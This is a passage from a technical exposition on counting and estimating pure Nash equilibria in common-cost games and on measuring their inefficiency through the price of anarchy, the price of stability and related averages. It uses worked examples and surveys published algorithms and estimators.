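These results are about the worst case, but many costs have a structure that makes counting easy. Two players are linked if some term of the cost depends on both of their choices. Groups of players with no links between them play separate games, so the number of equilibria of the whole game is the product of the numbers for the groups. In the ten-copy game, this means checking 49 profiles for each of ten pairs, or 490 in all.

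We can count equilibria by cost if we multiply polynomials instead of numbers. The pair game has one equilibrium with cost 4, two with cost 8 and two with cost 20, so its polynomial is z⁴ + 2z⁸ + 2z²⁰. The coefficient of z^c in the tenth power of this polynomial is the number of equilibria of the ten-copy game with cost c. For example, 20 equilibria have cost 44.

Dynamic programming often works when each player interacts with only a few others. Suppose the radio stations stand in a line and each interferes only with its immediate neighbours. Whether an operator is content then depends only on their own choice and those of the two neighbours. We can therefore go along the line and record, for each combination of choices by the latest two stations, the number of ways to fill in the earlier choices so that everyone except the latest operator is content. We update these counts as we add each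 station. With K strategies per player, this takes about nK³ steps, or roughly 7,000 for 20 players with seven strategies each.

For the radio stations the calculation is even shorter. In an equilibrium, consecutive stations on air are two or three places apart, so the number of equilibria for n stations is the number for n − 2 plus the number for n − 3. Lines of one, two and three stations have 1, 2 and 2 equilibria, so 57 additions give the count for 60 stations, which is 20,330,163. Checking every profile would take 2,000 years. The equilibrium costs range from 30, when every other station is on air, to 40, when every third station is.

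The saving from dynamic programming depends on how many choices the algorithm has to store at once, because the work grows exponentially with that number. In a dense network, the check for nearly every operator involves nearly all the others, so dynamic programming saves little over brute force.

### Counting with generating functions

The polynomial for the pair game is a simple generating function, an expression whose exponents label the things to be counted. Köppe, Ryan and Queyranne (2008), in *Rational Generating Functions and Integer Programming Games*, use generating functions that record the equilibria themselves. Write the profile (a, b) as the product sᵃtᵇ. The five equilibria of the pair game become

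st + s²t² + s³t³ + s⁴t⁴ + s⁵t⁵ = (st − s⁶t⁶) / (1 − st).

At s = t = 1, the left side equals 5. The right side is 0/0 there but approaches 5 as s and t approach 1. The fraction is hardly longer if the equilibria run from (1, 1) to (1,000,000,000, 1,000,000,000), so it can represent a huge set without listing its members.

In 1994 Alexander Barvinok found a way to compute such short fractions for the whole-number points in any region bounded by linear inequalities, which is efficient when the number of variables is fixed. In 2003 he and Kevin Woods showed how to combine the fractions for several sets into the fraction for their intersection, union or difference, and how to drop a variable from such a region.

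Köppe and colleagues express the equilibria as a difference of this kind. For a shared cost with whole-number values, their construction amounts to the following steps:

1. Add a variable w that may be any whole number from C(x) up to some fixed limit. If C is convex and made of linear pieces, the pairs (x, w) are the whole-number points of a single region bounded by linear inequalities.
2. For each player i, form all combinations of a pair (x, w) with another choice for player i and a second value w′, where w′ is at least the cost after the move and at most w − 1. Dropping the other choice and w′ leaves the pairs that fail for player i.
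3. Remove the failing pairs of every player. If w exceeds C(x), the pair fails even when player i stays put, so each remaining pair consists of an equilibrium and its exact cost.
4. Let all the variables in the resulting fraction approach 1 to obtain the number of equilibria.

The method is efficient when the total number of variables and the number of "convex" pieces in each player's payoff are fixed. A payoff is minus a cost, so a convex shared cost needs only one such piece, and the number of linear pieces in the cost itself need not be fixed. Suppose two players choose whole numbers x and y from 0 to a billion and share the cost 4|x − y| + |x + y − 9|, which has four linear pieces. The equilibria are the 1,000,000,001 profiles with x = y, since closing a gap by one saves 4 and adds at most 1.

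The method also works for the pair game, because only the cost at whole numbers matters and straight lines can join those values. Each of the game's two squared terms then has 12 linear pieces, so their sum has 144. With numbers up to M, the sum would have about 4M² pieces, so the method is no longer efficient for very large M.

Köppe and colleagues use the same fraction to list the equilibria one at a time with a bounded wait between them, to count those in which a player makes a particular choice, and to find the highest and lowest equilibrium costs, which give the prices of anarchy and stability. All of this requires a fixed number of variables, so the theorem is useful for a few players with enormous ranges but not for 20 players with seven choices each.

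### One inequality for each unilateral move

Integer programming works better with many variables, although it is not guaranteed to be fast. An integer program optimises a linear function over whole-number variables that satisfy linear inequalities. Solvers usually drop the whole-number requirement, solve the easier problem and split it into cases when a variable is fractional. They also add cuts, which are inequalities that exclude the current solution but none of the solutions sought.

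Multiplied out, the pair game's cost is 11x² + 11y² − 18xy − 12x − 12y + 40. Player 1 can't gain by moving to k exactly when

11x² − 18xy − 12x ≤ 11k² − 18ky − 12k.

There is one such inequality for each k from 0 to 6, and seven more with x and y swapped. The products can be removed by encoding the choices. Let p_a be 1 if player 1 chooses a and 0 otherwise, let q_b do the same for player 2, and let z_ab be 1 if both choices occur. If c_ab is the entry in the cost table, the shared cost is the linear expression C = Σ c_ab z_ab. The constraints are

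- Σ_a p_a = 1 and Σ_b q_b = 1, so that each player makes one choice,
- Σ_b z_ab = p_a for every a and Σ_a z_ab = q_b for every b, so that z matches the choices,
- C ≤ Σ_b c_kb q_b for every k, so that player 1 can't gain by moving to k,
- C ≤ Σ_a c_ak p_a for every k, so that player 2 can't either.

For player 1's move to 3, for instance, the third line is

C ≤ 103q₀ + 48q₁ + 15q₂ + 4q₃ + 15q₄ + 48q₅ + 103q₆.

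The solutions of the whole system are exactly the five equilibria. A game with n players and K strategies each has nK of these inequalities, so the ten-copy game has 140.

The Zero Regrets algorithm, which Gabriele Dragotto and Rosario Scatamacchia published in 2023, adds the inequalities only as it needs them. To find the worst equilibrium of the pair game, start with none and maximise C. The solver might return (0, 6), with cost 364. Player 1's best response to 6 is 5, and player 2's best response to 0 is 1, so we add the inequalities for these two moves:

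- C ≤ 255q₀ + 164q₁ + 95q₂ + 48q₃ + 23q₄ + 20q₅ + 39q₆,
- C ≤ 39p₀ + 20p₁ + 23p₂ + 48p₃ + 95p₄ + 164p₅ + 255p₆.

The highest-cost profile that satisfies both is (5, 1), with cost 164. From there, player 1's best response is 1 and player 2's is 5. Adding the inequalities for these two moves lowers the maximum cost to 20, at (1, 1) and (5, 5). Neither player gains by deviating from either profile, so both are equilibria and the worst equilibrium has cost 20. The search used four of the 14 inequalities and did not list the other equilibria.

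The equilibria can be counted by excluding each one as the solver finds it and solving again. The cut p₁ + q₁ ≤ 1 removes only (1, 1). The solver next returns (5, 5), followed by two profiles with cost 15 that aren't equilibria and lead to four more inequalities. It then returns (2, 2), (4, 4) and (3, 3). No solution remains after that, which proves that there are five equilibria.

Every equilibrium needs its own cut, so listing all 9,765,625 equilibria of the ten-copy game this way is impractical. We can still list the different equilibrium costs. After finding a worst equilibrium with cost 20, we add the constraint C ≤ 19 and maximise again. The pair game has three equilibrium costs, and the ten-copy game has only 38.

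In a common-cost game, we can find the best equilibrium by minimising C, without using these inequalities. When players' costs differ, we need the inequalities to find the best equilibrium too.

### Constraints, real numbers and boxes

If the players share a constraint, a move may be possible against some choices of the others and impossible against others. Hao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Equilibria in Integer Programming Games with Shared Constraints*, handle this with a term that switches the inequality off. Suppose two players choose whole numbers from 0 to 6, must supply at least six items in total and share the cost x² + y². Player 1's inequality for a move to k is

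x² + y² ≤ k² + y² + 72δ,

where δ is 0 if k + y ≥ 6 and 1 otherwise. At (2, 4) a move to 1 would leave the total at five, so δ = 1, and the inequality holds because no profile costs more than 72. At (3, 4) a move to 2 is allowed, and the inequality would require 25 ≤ 20, which excludes the profile. The seven profiles with x + y = 6 remain. Hao and colleagues prove that such inequalities always describe the equilibria exactly. Their solver adds them during one continuous search instead of starting again each time.

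The algorithm in *Branch-and-Cut for Mixed-Integer Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Duguet, Harks and colleagues, 2025) allows some choices to be real numbers and stops at the first equilibrium it finds. With such choices, a game whose data are all rational may have only irrational equilibria. *When do Mixed-Integer Games Admit Rational Equilibria?* (Duguet, Harks and colleagues, 2026) gives a three-player example whose only equilibrium has a player choosing 2 − 2√2.

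Other methods list all equilibria by discarding whole boxes of profiles. Simone Sagratella proposed a branching method of this kind in 2016 for costs that are convex in each player's own choice. Stefan Schwarze and Oliver Stein later dropped the convexity assumption and added a pruning rule based on derivatives. In the pair game, if player 1 lowers their number by 1, the cost changes by 18y + 23 − 22x. When x is at least 4 and y is at most 3, the change is −11 or less, so a single calculation rules out 12 profiles.

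### Sizes and running times

Most published tests use knapsack games, in which each player packs items under a weight limit and may gain or lose from what the others pack. Two players with 75 items each have up to 2¹⁵⁰ profiles. According to the branch-and-cut study by Duguet and colleagues, Zero Regrets solved all the two-player games tested with up to 75 items and seven of nine with 100. The more general branch-and-cut method solved only one of nine games with 75 items.

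Duguet and colleagues also compared their branch-and-cut method with Schwarze and Stein's method on 56 games. Each game had two or three players, and each player chose two to five whole numbers from −5 to 5. Branch-and-cut solved 52 of the games, 19 of them by proving that no equilibrium exists, and Schwarze and Stein's method solved 21. Where both found an equilibrium, branch-and-cut was on average 6.8 times as fast, but Schwarze and Stein's method is designed to find every equilibrium. The smallest games have at most 14,641 profiles, which brute force would check in a fraction of a second, while both methods took more than a second.

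Hao and colleagues ran their algorithm on 3,300 games with shared constraints, with a limit of ten minutes each. They found an equilibrium in 3,257 games and proved that 16 others have none. For 3,206 games, they also proved that no other equilibrium has a lower total cost. The table gives some of their results. The average times include the runs that reached the limit.

| Type of game | Games | Equilibrium found | Average time |
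|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing, 4 to 10 players, identical bins and items | 842 | 820 | 8.4 s |
| Bin packing, 4 to 10 players, varied bins and items | 842 | 842 | 6.1 s |
| Routing through a network with tight capacities | 64 | 64 | 94.9 s |
| Knapsack, 2 to 4 players, up to 50 items | 1,260 | 1,260 | 0.15 s |
| Knapsack, up to 50 players | 156 | 156 | 126.2 s |
| Knapsack in which players often harm each other | 24 | 11 | 386.6 s |

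The 1,260 smaller knapsack games come from Duguet and colleagues, whose method solved 34 per cent of them within an hour. One likely reason it solved fewer than the method of Hao and colleagues is that its cuts for games with shared constraints hold only in one branch of the search, so the solver has to derive new ones elsewhere, sometimes more than 100,000 in a single game. The inequalities of Hao and colleagues hold in every branch, and none of these games needed more than 172 of them when the solver stopped at the first equilibrium.

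Hao and colleagues point out that these knapsack games are also unusually easy. Each player's cost depends only on their own items, so the total cost is a potential and its minimum is an equilibrium. Minimising it without any equilibrium inequalities took 0.06 seconds on average. In common-cost games the minimum of the total cost is also an equilibrium, and the inequalities matter when one looks for the worst equilibrium. Hao and colleagues minimise the total cost and Duguet and colleagues stop at the first equilibrium, so neither study measures how long a search for the worst one takes.

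## Estimating the number of equilibria from samples

When a game has no structure we can use to count its equilibria exactly, we can still estimate their number by sampling. We only need to be able to compute the cost of any given profile. We can test random profiles and see what fraction are equilibria, or let the players descend from random starting profiles and see how often they end at the same equilibria.

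### Testing random profiles

Draw N profiles at random, each equally likely, and check every one. If Y of them are equilibria and the game has S profiles, the estimate is S · Y/N. It is correct on average for any cost function. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is

S · √(f(1 − f)/N),

where f is the true fraction of profiles that are equilibria. When f is small, this is about 1/√Y of the estimate, so 100 hits give an error of about 10 per cent and 10,000 hits an error of about 1 per cent, however large the game is. For 20 players with two choices each and costs in random order, 10,000 tests produce about 476 hits. The estimate then lies around 49,900, with a standard error of about 2,200.

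If there are no hits, the formula gives an estimate of zero and, with Y/N in place of f, an error of zero, which can't be right because a finite common-cost game always has an equilibrium. The probability of N misses is (1 − f)^N, or about e^(−fN), which falls to 5 per cent when fN is about 3. So we can still say with 95 per cent confidence that f is below about 3/N.

*Simple Random Sampling Estimation of the Number of Local Optima* (Alyahya and Rowe, 2016) recommends the Agresti–Coull interval, which in effect adds two hits and two misses to the sample before applying the usual formula. If the sample contains no hits, the nonzero estimate at the centre of the interval comes entirely from the two added hits.

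The ten-copy game has about 8 × 10¹⁶ profiles, and one in 8.2 billion is an equilibrium. A million tests will almost certainly find none. The 3/N rule then gives an upper bound of 240 billion equilibria, which is correct but about 25,000 times the actual number. Finding 100 equilibria would take about 800 billion tests, or a little over a day at a billion comparisons per second. With twenty pairs instead of ten, finding a single equilibrium would take about half a million years.

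The method therefore depends on how fast the fraction of equilibria shrinks as the number of players grows. For number partitioning, Alyahya and Rowe quote a formula from statistical physics that gives a fraction of about 2.76/n^1.5 for n items of random size. The other rows of the table follow from the counts given earlier.

| Shared cost | Fraction of profiles that are equilibria | Tests per hit with 100 players |
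|---|---|---|
| Random order, two choices each | 1/(n + 1) | 101 |
| Number partitioning | about 2.76/n^1.5 | about 360 |
| Random quadratic cost, two choices each | roughly e^(−0.494n) | about 3 × 10²¹ |
| Copies of the pair game | 9.8^(−n/2) | about 4 × 10⁴⁹ |

For number partitioning with 1,000 items, Alyahya and Rowe calculate that 7.6 million tests give the fraction to within a tenth of its value with 99 per cent confidence. They also studied random knapsack problems, where a change adds or removes items. With 100 items and about 55,000 tests, the estimates were accurate when an optimum was defined as a packing that no change to one item could improve, which corresponds to an equilibrium with one player per item. When the definition also required that no change to two items at once could improve the packing, only about one packing in 100,000 was an optimum, and the lower end of the confidence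 interval was negative.

### Descending from random starts

Best-response descent always ends at an equilibrium, so every sample yields one. In the pair game with player 1 moving first, descent ends at (1, 1) if player 2 starts at 0 or 1, at (5, 5) if player 2 starts at 5 or 6, and at (k, k) if player 2 starts at k = 2, 3 or 4. A random start therefore leads to (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 5) with probabilities 2/7, 1/7, 1/7, 1/7 and 2/7.

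Each of these probabilities is the fraction of all profiles that lie in an equilibrium's basin. In the ten-copy game, with one player in each pair moving first, these fractions multiply across the copies. The optimum's fraction is 1/7¹⁰, so about one descent in 282 million reaches it. Each of the 1,024 worst equilibria is 1,024 times as likely to be reached.

With two players and no ties, one descent from each of player 2's strategies, with player 1 moving first, finds every equilibrium without random starts. This works because player 1's best response to player 2's strategy in an equilibrium reaches that equilibrium in one move. The pair game takes seven descents. With many players, the same method needs a start for every combination of strategies of the players other than the first mover.

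### Counting from repeats

Suppose a game has v equilibria with basins of equal size. Any two descents end at the same equilibrium with probability 1/v, just as two people share a birthday with probability 1/365. N descents form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so if M of these pairs match, a natural estimate of v is

N(N − 1)/(2M).

A first match becomes likely after about 1.2√v descents. Sánchez-Díaz and Mengshoel (2024), in *Estimating the Number of Local Optima in Multimodal Pseudo-Boolean Functions*, use the birthday paradox "in reverse" to estimate the number of optima from such matches, and test the idea on an artificial problem in which they can set that number.

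If the basins have shares p_1 to p_v, two descents match with probability Σp², the sum of the squared shares, so the estimate is really aimed at 1/Σp². This is never more than v. The average share is 1/v, and

Σ(p − 1/v)² = Σp² − 1/v.

The left side is a sum of squares, so Σp² is at least 1/v, with equality only if all basins have the same size. Unequal basins make matches more frequent, so the game appears to have fewer equilibria than it does.

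For the pair game Σp² is 11/49, so the estimate converges to 4.45 instead of the true count, 5. With ten copies of the game, both numbers are raised to the tenth power, and the estimate converges to about 3.1 million when the true count is 9,765,625. About 25,000 descents produce 100 matching pairs, which is far less work than 800 billion random tests, but running more descents does not remove this bias.

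If we knew the share p of each equilibrium we reached, we could remove the bias by averaging 1/p over the descents. An equilibrium with share p is reached with probability p and contributes 1/p, so each one adds 1 to the expected average. In the ten-copy game, where the shares are easy to calculate, 10,000 descents would give the count to within about 1.5 per cent.

In most games we have to estimate the shares too. Hernando Rodríguez (2015), in *Instances of Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, compares two methods. One counts how many random starts lead to the equilibrium, which is impractical when its share is one in millions. The other samples starting points at each distance from the equilibrium and weights the results by the number of points at that distance. The second method generally came closer to the true basin sizes but took more computation, and neither was consistently better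 for the optimum's basin.

We can also avoid estimating p by running one descent and counting how many more it takes until another ends at the same equilibrium. The average wait for that equilibrium is 1/p, so over many repetitions, each with a new first descent, the waits average v. But in the ten-copy game the average wait is almost ten million descents.

### Basins when costs are in random order

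*Basins of Attraction in Two-Player Random Ordinal Potential Games* describes how unequal the basins are when two players have K strategies each, costs are in random order and K is large. The proof fills the table with costs from lowest to highest, putting each in a random empty cell. A cost that lands in an empty row and an empty column is an equilibrium. If it lands in an empty column but an occupied row, it is the lowest cost in that column, so player 1 moves to that row. Descent then continues to the equilibrium that the row already leads to, and the column joins that equilibrium's basin. Low-cost equilibria enter the table early, so more columns can join their basins.

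The (εK)th-best equilibrium attracts e^√(1−2ε) columns on average, where ε runs from 0 to 1/2 because there are about K/2 equilibria. This is about 2.7 columns for the best equilibrium and 1 for the worst. The better half of the equilibria attract 59 per cent of starts. The players reach an equilibrium of average rank about 0.22K, compared with 0.25K if all equilibria were equally likely, so descent is only slightly better than picking one at random. In a game of 1,000 by 1,000, descent finds the optimum about once in 370 attempts.

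The pair game has the opposite pattern, since its two worst equilibria have the largest basins. Descent favours good equilibria on average over random tables, but a particular cost function can reverse this tendency.

Basin sizes also vary by chance among equilibria of similar rank, and the same construction gives the amount of variation. A basin with a rows and b columns gains columns at a rate proportional to a and rows at a rate proportional to b. The average squared size calculated from these rates gives Σp² ≈ 2.79/K. The birthday estimate therefore targets about 0.36K, 28 per cent below the true count of about 0.5K.

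Descents in these games are short. Karelas and colleagues show that, with n strategies per player, the average number of chains of k successive best responses is about 2n/k! when k is small compared with √n. With a million strategies per player, a game has five or six chains of length nine on average, and almost never has one of length twelve. The length of the longest chain grows like log n/log log n.

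Descent sampling can also work in the model of Mimun and colleagues, where the players' payoffs agree in only some profiles. If the probability of agreement is fixed and above zero, the probability that descent reaches a pure equilibrium tends to one as the game grows.

### Allowing for equilibria not yet seen

Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate the number of species, or of animals, from repeated catches. In capture–recapture methods, a larger share of animals caught only once suggests a larger population. Here each descent corresponds to a catch and each equilibrium to an animal. Let r be the number of different equilibria found in N descents, b_1 the number found exactly once and b_2 the number found exactly twice.

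The jackknife leaves out each descent in turn and measures how much r falls. It falls by one if no other descent reached the same equilibrium, and otherwise doesn't change. If the shortfall in r shrinks in proportion to 1/N, this gives the estimate r + b_1(N − 1)/N. Since neither r nor b_1 can exceed N, the estimate is never more than 2N, however many equilibria there are.

An estimator that Chao published in 1984 has no such limit:

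r + b_1²/(2b_2).

For an equilibrium with share p, write λ = Np for the expected number of visits. The probabilities of no visit, one visit and two visits are close to e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(Σλe^(−λ))² ≤ Σe^(−λ) · Σλ²e^(−λ).

The square of the average of b_1 is at most twice the average of b_2 times the average number of unseen equilibria. So b_1²/(2b_2) is a lower estimate of the number of unseen equilibria, and it is accurate when the basins are equal in size.

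The table shows the results to expect for the ten-copy game, which has about 9.8 million equilibria.

| Descents | Different equilibria found | Birthday estimate | Jackknife | Chao's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 98,000 | 3.1 million | 0.2 million | 3.2 million |
| 1 million | 870,000 | 3.1 million | 1.6 million | 4.2 million |
| 10 million | 4.6 million | 3.1 million | 7.0 million | 7.4 million |
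| 20 million | 6.3 million | 3.1 million | 8.7 million | 8.3 million |

After ten million descents, the birthday estimate is lower than the number of equilibria already found. Chao's estimate starts close to the birthday estimate and improves with more descents, but it is still about 15 per cent too low after twice as many descents as there are equilibria.

Chao and Lee later added a correction for unequal basins, based on the coverage, which is the combined share of the basins found so far. They estimate it by 1 − b_1/N. After a million descents in the ten-copy game the coverage is only about 23 per cent, so the next descent has about a 77 per cent chance of finding a new equilibrium. The correction raises the estimate only slightly, from 4.2 million to about 4.4 million. The repeats come mostly from the large basins, so they give little information about how many small ones remain.

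### Tests against known counts

Hernando Rodríguez compared nine estimators on problems with known numbers of local optima, in work first published as *An Evaluation of Methods for Estimating the Number of Local Optima* (2013). The problems were optimisation tasks, such as finding a short round trip or scheduling jobs, but the results carry over to games because the estimators use only the record of which endpoints recur.

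The estimates were close when artificial basins were similar in size, but far too low when the basins were very unequal. Real problems mostly had unequal basins. For random round trips through 15 cities, which had between 97 and 1,087 optima, the best method had an average error of 34 per cent after 1,000 descents. After 10,000 descents, the best methods were still off by about 15 per cent.

The ranking of the estimators changes with the sample size. On a scheduling problem with 8,194 optima, 600 descents gave average estimates of 803 from the jackknife, 1,445 from Chao's 1984 estimator and 2,080 from the better of two Chao–Lee versions. But to come within 5 per cent of the true number in 95 of 100 runs, the jackknife needed about 570,000 descents and Chao's estimator about a million. In the ten-copy game, too, the jackknife overtakes Chao's estimate, between 10 and 20 million descents. Hernando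 Rodríguez recommends the jackknife for samples that are large compared with the number of optima and Chao–Lee for small ones, but one has to know roughly how many optima there are to tell whether a sample is large.

Methods that model the basin sizes explicitly were less reliable. Garnier and Kallel assume that the sizes follow a gamma distribution. Hernando Rodríguez dropped their method after preliminary runs because its results depended too much on the sample size. An estimator by Chao and Bunge, which is optimal under a related model, ranked among the best on average but sometimes gave absurd results. For a problem with 6,485 optima, its average estimate was 1,345 after 450 descents, 53,853 after 500 and 519 after 550.

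### A lower bound for any basin sizes

Unequal basins make the estimates unreliable, but a lower bound calculated as if the basins were equal remains valid. If two equilibria have shares p and q, the probability that N descents all end at different equilibria depends on these shares only through p + q and pq, and it does not fall when pq rises. Replacing both shares by their average keeps p + q the same and raises pq, so the chance of avoiding a repeat is greatest when all basins are equal. If a run without repeats would be too unlikely with v equal basins, it would therefore be at least as unlikely with v unequal ones.

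If the first repeat comes at descent τ, there are at least about τ²/6 equilibria, with 95 per cent confidence. In the ten-copy game the first repeat typically comes after about 2,200 descents, giving a lower bound of about 800,000. The Schnabel census, another method from ecology, uses the number of different equilibria found in a fixed number of descents. With 10,000 descents, about 16 of them repeats, it gives a lower bound of about 2 million. Eremeev and Reeves (2003), in *On Confidence Intervals for the Number of Local Optima*, introduced such bounds to the study of local search.

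Descents cannot give an upper bound in the same way, because they may miss any number of equilibria with tiny basins. Alyahya and Rowe suggest taking the upper bound from random tests and the lower bound from descents. For the ten-copy game, a million tests and 10,000 descents would place the number of equilibria between about 2 million and 240 billion.

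## Measuring the loss

At the worst equilibria of the pair game, each player's cost is 20, although it would be 4 at (3, 3). Economists call such dominated outcomes Pareto-inefficient. In a common-cost game, every profile except the optima is Pareto-inefficient.

In the prisoner's dilemma, joint confession is also Pareto-dominated, but joint silence isn't an equilibrium, so the suspects need an enforceable agreement. The players of the pair game only need to move to (3, 3) together, because nobody then gains by deviating.

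Some authors compare an equilibrium only with other equilibria. *Pure Nash Equilibria* (Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello, 2011) calls a pure equilibrium Pareto optimal if no other pure equilibrium is strictly better for every player. Joint confession in the prisoner's dilemma passes this test because it is the only equilibrium. In a finite common-cost game, this definition agrees with the usual one, which considers all outcomes, because the optimum is itself an equilibrium and every player prefers it to any outcome with a higher cost.

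Domination depends only on how the players rank the profiles. To measure how much they lose, we need costs whose size is meaningful, such as hours or money, and a way to combine them if they differ between players. *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2007) names the total cost and the highest individual cost as the two usual choices. In one example, m jobs each pick one of m machines at random, and each job's cost is the number of jobs on its machine. The expected total cost is less than twice the optimum, but the expected load of the busiest machine grows without limit with m, while the best possible load stays at 1. With a common cost C and n players, the total is nC and the highest individual cost is C, so both choices give the same ratio to the optimum.

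### The worst and the best equilibrium

Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced the price of anarchy in 1999 as the "coordination ratio", and Papadimitriou gave it its present name in 2001. The price of stability is the cost of the best equilibrium, instead of the worst, divided by the cost of the optimum. Andreas Schulz and Nicolás Stier-Moses first studied it in 2003, and Elliot Anshelevich and colleagues named it a year later.

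In a finite common-cost game the price of stability is always 1, because the optimum is an equilibrium. Roughgarden and Tardos interpret the price of stability as the loss that remains when a designer proposes an outcome and the players are free to reject it. In a common-cost game the designer can propose the optimum, and no player can gain by deviating alone. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, with a total of six years in prison against two at the optimum, so the price of stability and the price of anarchy are both 3.

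Apt and Schäfer (2013), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add a multiple α of the total cost to each player's own cost. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which an optimum becomes an equilibrium, so it measures how much players would have to care about the group. In the prisoner's dilemma, each suspect has a cost of 1 + 2α if both stay silent, and one who confesses alone has a cost of 4α, so the selfishness level is 1/2. It is 0 whenever the price of stability is 1, and therefore in every finite common-cost game. In a common-cost game, a larger α would not remove the bad equilibria, because each player's cost would become (1 + αn)C, which ranks the profiles exactly as C does. The hikers at the bridge could therefore still be stuck in a bad equilibrium even if they were perfectly altruistic.

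The price of anarchy of a common-cost game can be any number from 1 upwards. Suppose meeting at the bridge costs the hikers B hours instead of 3, and going to different places costs B + 7. Meeting at the hut still costs 1 and both meeting places are still equilibria, so the price of anarchy is B. Convexity doesn't limit the ratio when choices are whole numbers. If the players of the pair game choose from 0 to 100, the target is 100 and the mismatch weight is 99, then (25, 25) is an equilibrium with cost 2,504. The optimum, (50, 50), still costs 4, so the price of anarchy is 626. If the optimum costs more than zero, the price of anarchy is 1 when the cost has Ui's midpoint property, or when it is differentiable and jointly convex and choices are real-valued.

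In a common-cost game, a price of anarchy above 1 always indicates Pareto inefficiency, but it may not when players' costs differ. Suppose player 1 alone decides between two outcomes, with costs to players 1 and 2 of (1, 100) and (2, 2). Player 1 chooses the first, so the total cost is 101 instead of 4, but the outcome is Pareto-efficient because player 1 would be worse off under the second. *Non-Cooperative Scheduling of Multiple Bag-of-Task Applications* (2007) describes computing systems in which the price of anarchy is unbounded even though the equilibria are Pareto-optimal, and therefore questions its use as a measure of Pareto inefficiency.

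### Typical equilibria

One very bad equilibrium is enough to make the price of anarchy large, however many good ones there are. In the pair game the five equilibria cost 20, 8, 4, 8 and 20, an average of 12, which is three times the optimum. Best-response descent from a random start reaches the two worst more often than the others, so the average cost after descent is higher, at 100/7, or about 3.6 times the optimum. A profile picked at random costs 92 on average, far more than even the worst equilibrium.

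In the ten-copy game the optimum costs 40 and the worst equilibria cost 200, so the price of anarchy is still 5. An equilibrium picked at random costs 120 on average, with a standard deviation of about 21. About one equilibrium in 9,500 costs 200, but descent ends at one of these about once in 270 attempts. With a thousand pairs the price of anarchy would still be 5, but the standard deviation would be less than 2 per cent of the average, so nearly all equilibria would cost about three times the optimum.

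Quattropani and Scarsini (2020), in *Efficiency of Equilibria in Games with Random Payoffs*, prove a similar concentration as the number of players grows, for games in which each player has two choices and independent random payoffs. When ties have probability zero, all pure equilibria, if any exist, give nearly the same payoff per player. When ties are possible, all but a vanishing fraction of them do, but the payoffs per player in the best and worst equilibria converge to different values.

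For payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which have no ties, their formulas give an average payoff of 0.667 at equilibrium and 0.815 at the social optimum. The equilibrium value is the average of the larger of two random payoffs, because each player's payoff only has to beat the payoff from their one alternative.

Players who share a random cost can do much worse relative to the optimum. Suppose 20 players have two choices each, and the common costs of the profiles are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The optimum costs about one millionth on average. An equilibrium is the cheapest of 21 profiles, itself and the 20 that a single player could reach by switching, so it costs 1/22, or about 0.045, on average. That is about 48,000 times as much as the optimum. Of the nearly 50,000 equilibria, only about one on average costs more than 0.40. The ratio is so large because the optimum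 is very close to zero. The average equilibrium costs only about 0.045 more than the optimum, while the average profile costs 0.5.

### Adding a constant to every cost

Adding a fixed fee of 96 to each player's cost in the pair game leaves the equilibria and their basins unchanged. But the worst equilibrium then costs 116 and the optimum 100, so the price of anarchy falls from 5 to 1.16. If we instead remove the constant 4 from the original cost, the optimum costs 0 and the ratio has no finite value. By the convention of Roughgarden and Tardos, a positive cost divided by zero counts as infinite, and zero divided by zero as 1.

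| Measure | Pair game | With 96 added | With 4 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the optimum | 4 | 100 | 0 |
| Worst equilibrium ÷ optimum | 5 | 1.16 | infinite |
| Average weighted by basins ÷ optimum | 3.57 | 1.10 | infinite |
| Plain average of equilibria ÷ optimum | 3 | 1.08 | infinite |
| Best equilibrium ÷ optimum | 1 | 1 | 1 by convention |
| Worst equilibrium − optimum | 16 | 16 | 16 |

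Rewriting payoffs as costs also changes the ratio between the optimum and an equilibrium, even though the players face the same decisions. In the games with uniform random payoffs, the optimal payoff is 1.22 times the equilibrium payoff. If each player's cost is 1 minus their payoff, the equilibrium costs 0.333 and the optimum 0.185, so the ratio is 1.80.

Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, define the average price of anarchy, which weights each equilibrium by the share of starting points that lead to it. Players start with random probabilities for their strategies and continuously shift probability towards the ones that do better than their current average, a rule from evolutionary game theory called replicator dynamics. Roughgarden and Tardos had written in 2007 that nobody had yet used an average of this kind successfully.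 The average price of anarchy always lies between the price of stability and the price of anarchy. In one family of coordination games, the price of anarchy grows in proportion to a parameter w, but the average is only between 1.15 and 1.21.

Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, show that this average can also be unbounded. In one of their examples, a common-cost game, two players each choose A or B. Each player's cost is w + 1 if they choose alike, w if the first chooses A and the second B, and 1 if the first chooses B and the second A. For any w above 1, the equilibria are the two profiles in which the players choose differently, and the price of anarchy is w.

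The average ratio depends on how the players are assumed to adjust. For w = 2, replicator dynamics reaches the cheaper equilibrium from about 74 per cent of starting points, so the average is about 1.26. Best-response descent from a random profile reaches each equilibrium half the time, so the average is 1.5. Under replicator dynamics the average never exceeds 2, however large w is.

Subtracting 1 − ε from every cost in the game with w = 2, where ε is a small positive number, does not change the paths of replicator dynamics. The equilibria then cost 1 + ε and ε, and the average ratio becomes 1 + 0.26/ε, which is about 27 for ε = 0.01 and grows without limit as ε shrinks.

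Piliouras and colleagues read this result in two ways. If the costs are exact measurements, even the averaged ratio has no general guarantee and must be calculated separately for each game. If the costs only represent the players' preferences, the ratio depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) raises a similar difficulty for settings such as matching and voting, where it is unclear what to divide by.

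The objection is weaker when zero has a natural meaning. If the players of the pair game really pay a fee of 96, their failure to coordinate adds only 16 per cent to their bills. Roughgarden and Tardos recommend a numerical objective only where costs have a concrete interpretation, such as money or delay, and otherwise suggest simply observing that an equilibrium is Pareto-inefficient. An abstract cost, such as a potential or a score invented to steer a group of machines, usually has no natural zero.

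### Differences and baselines

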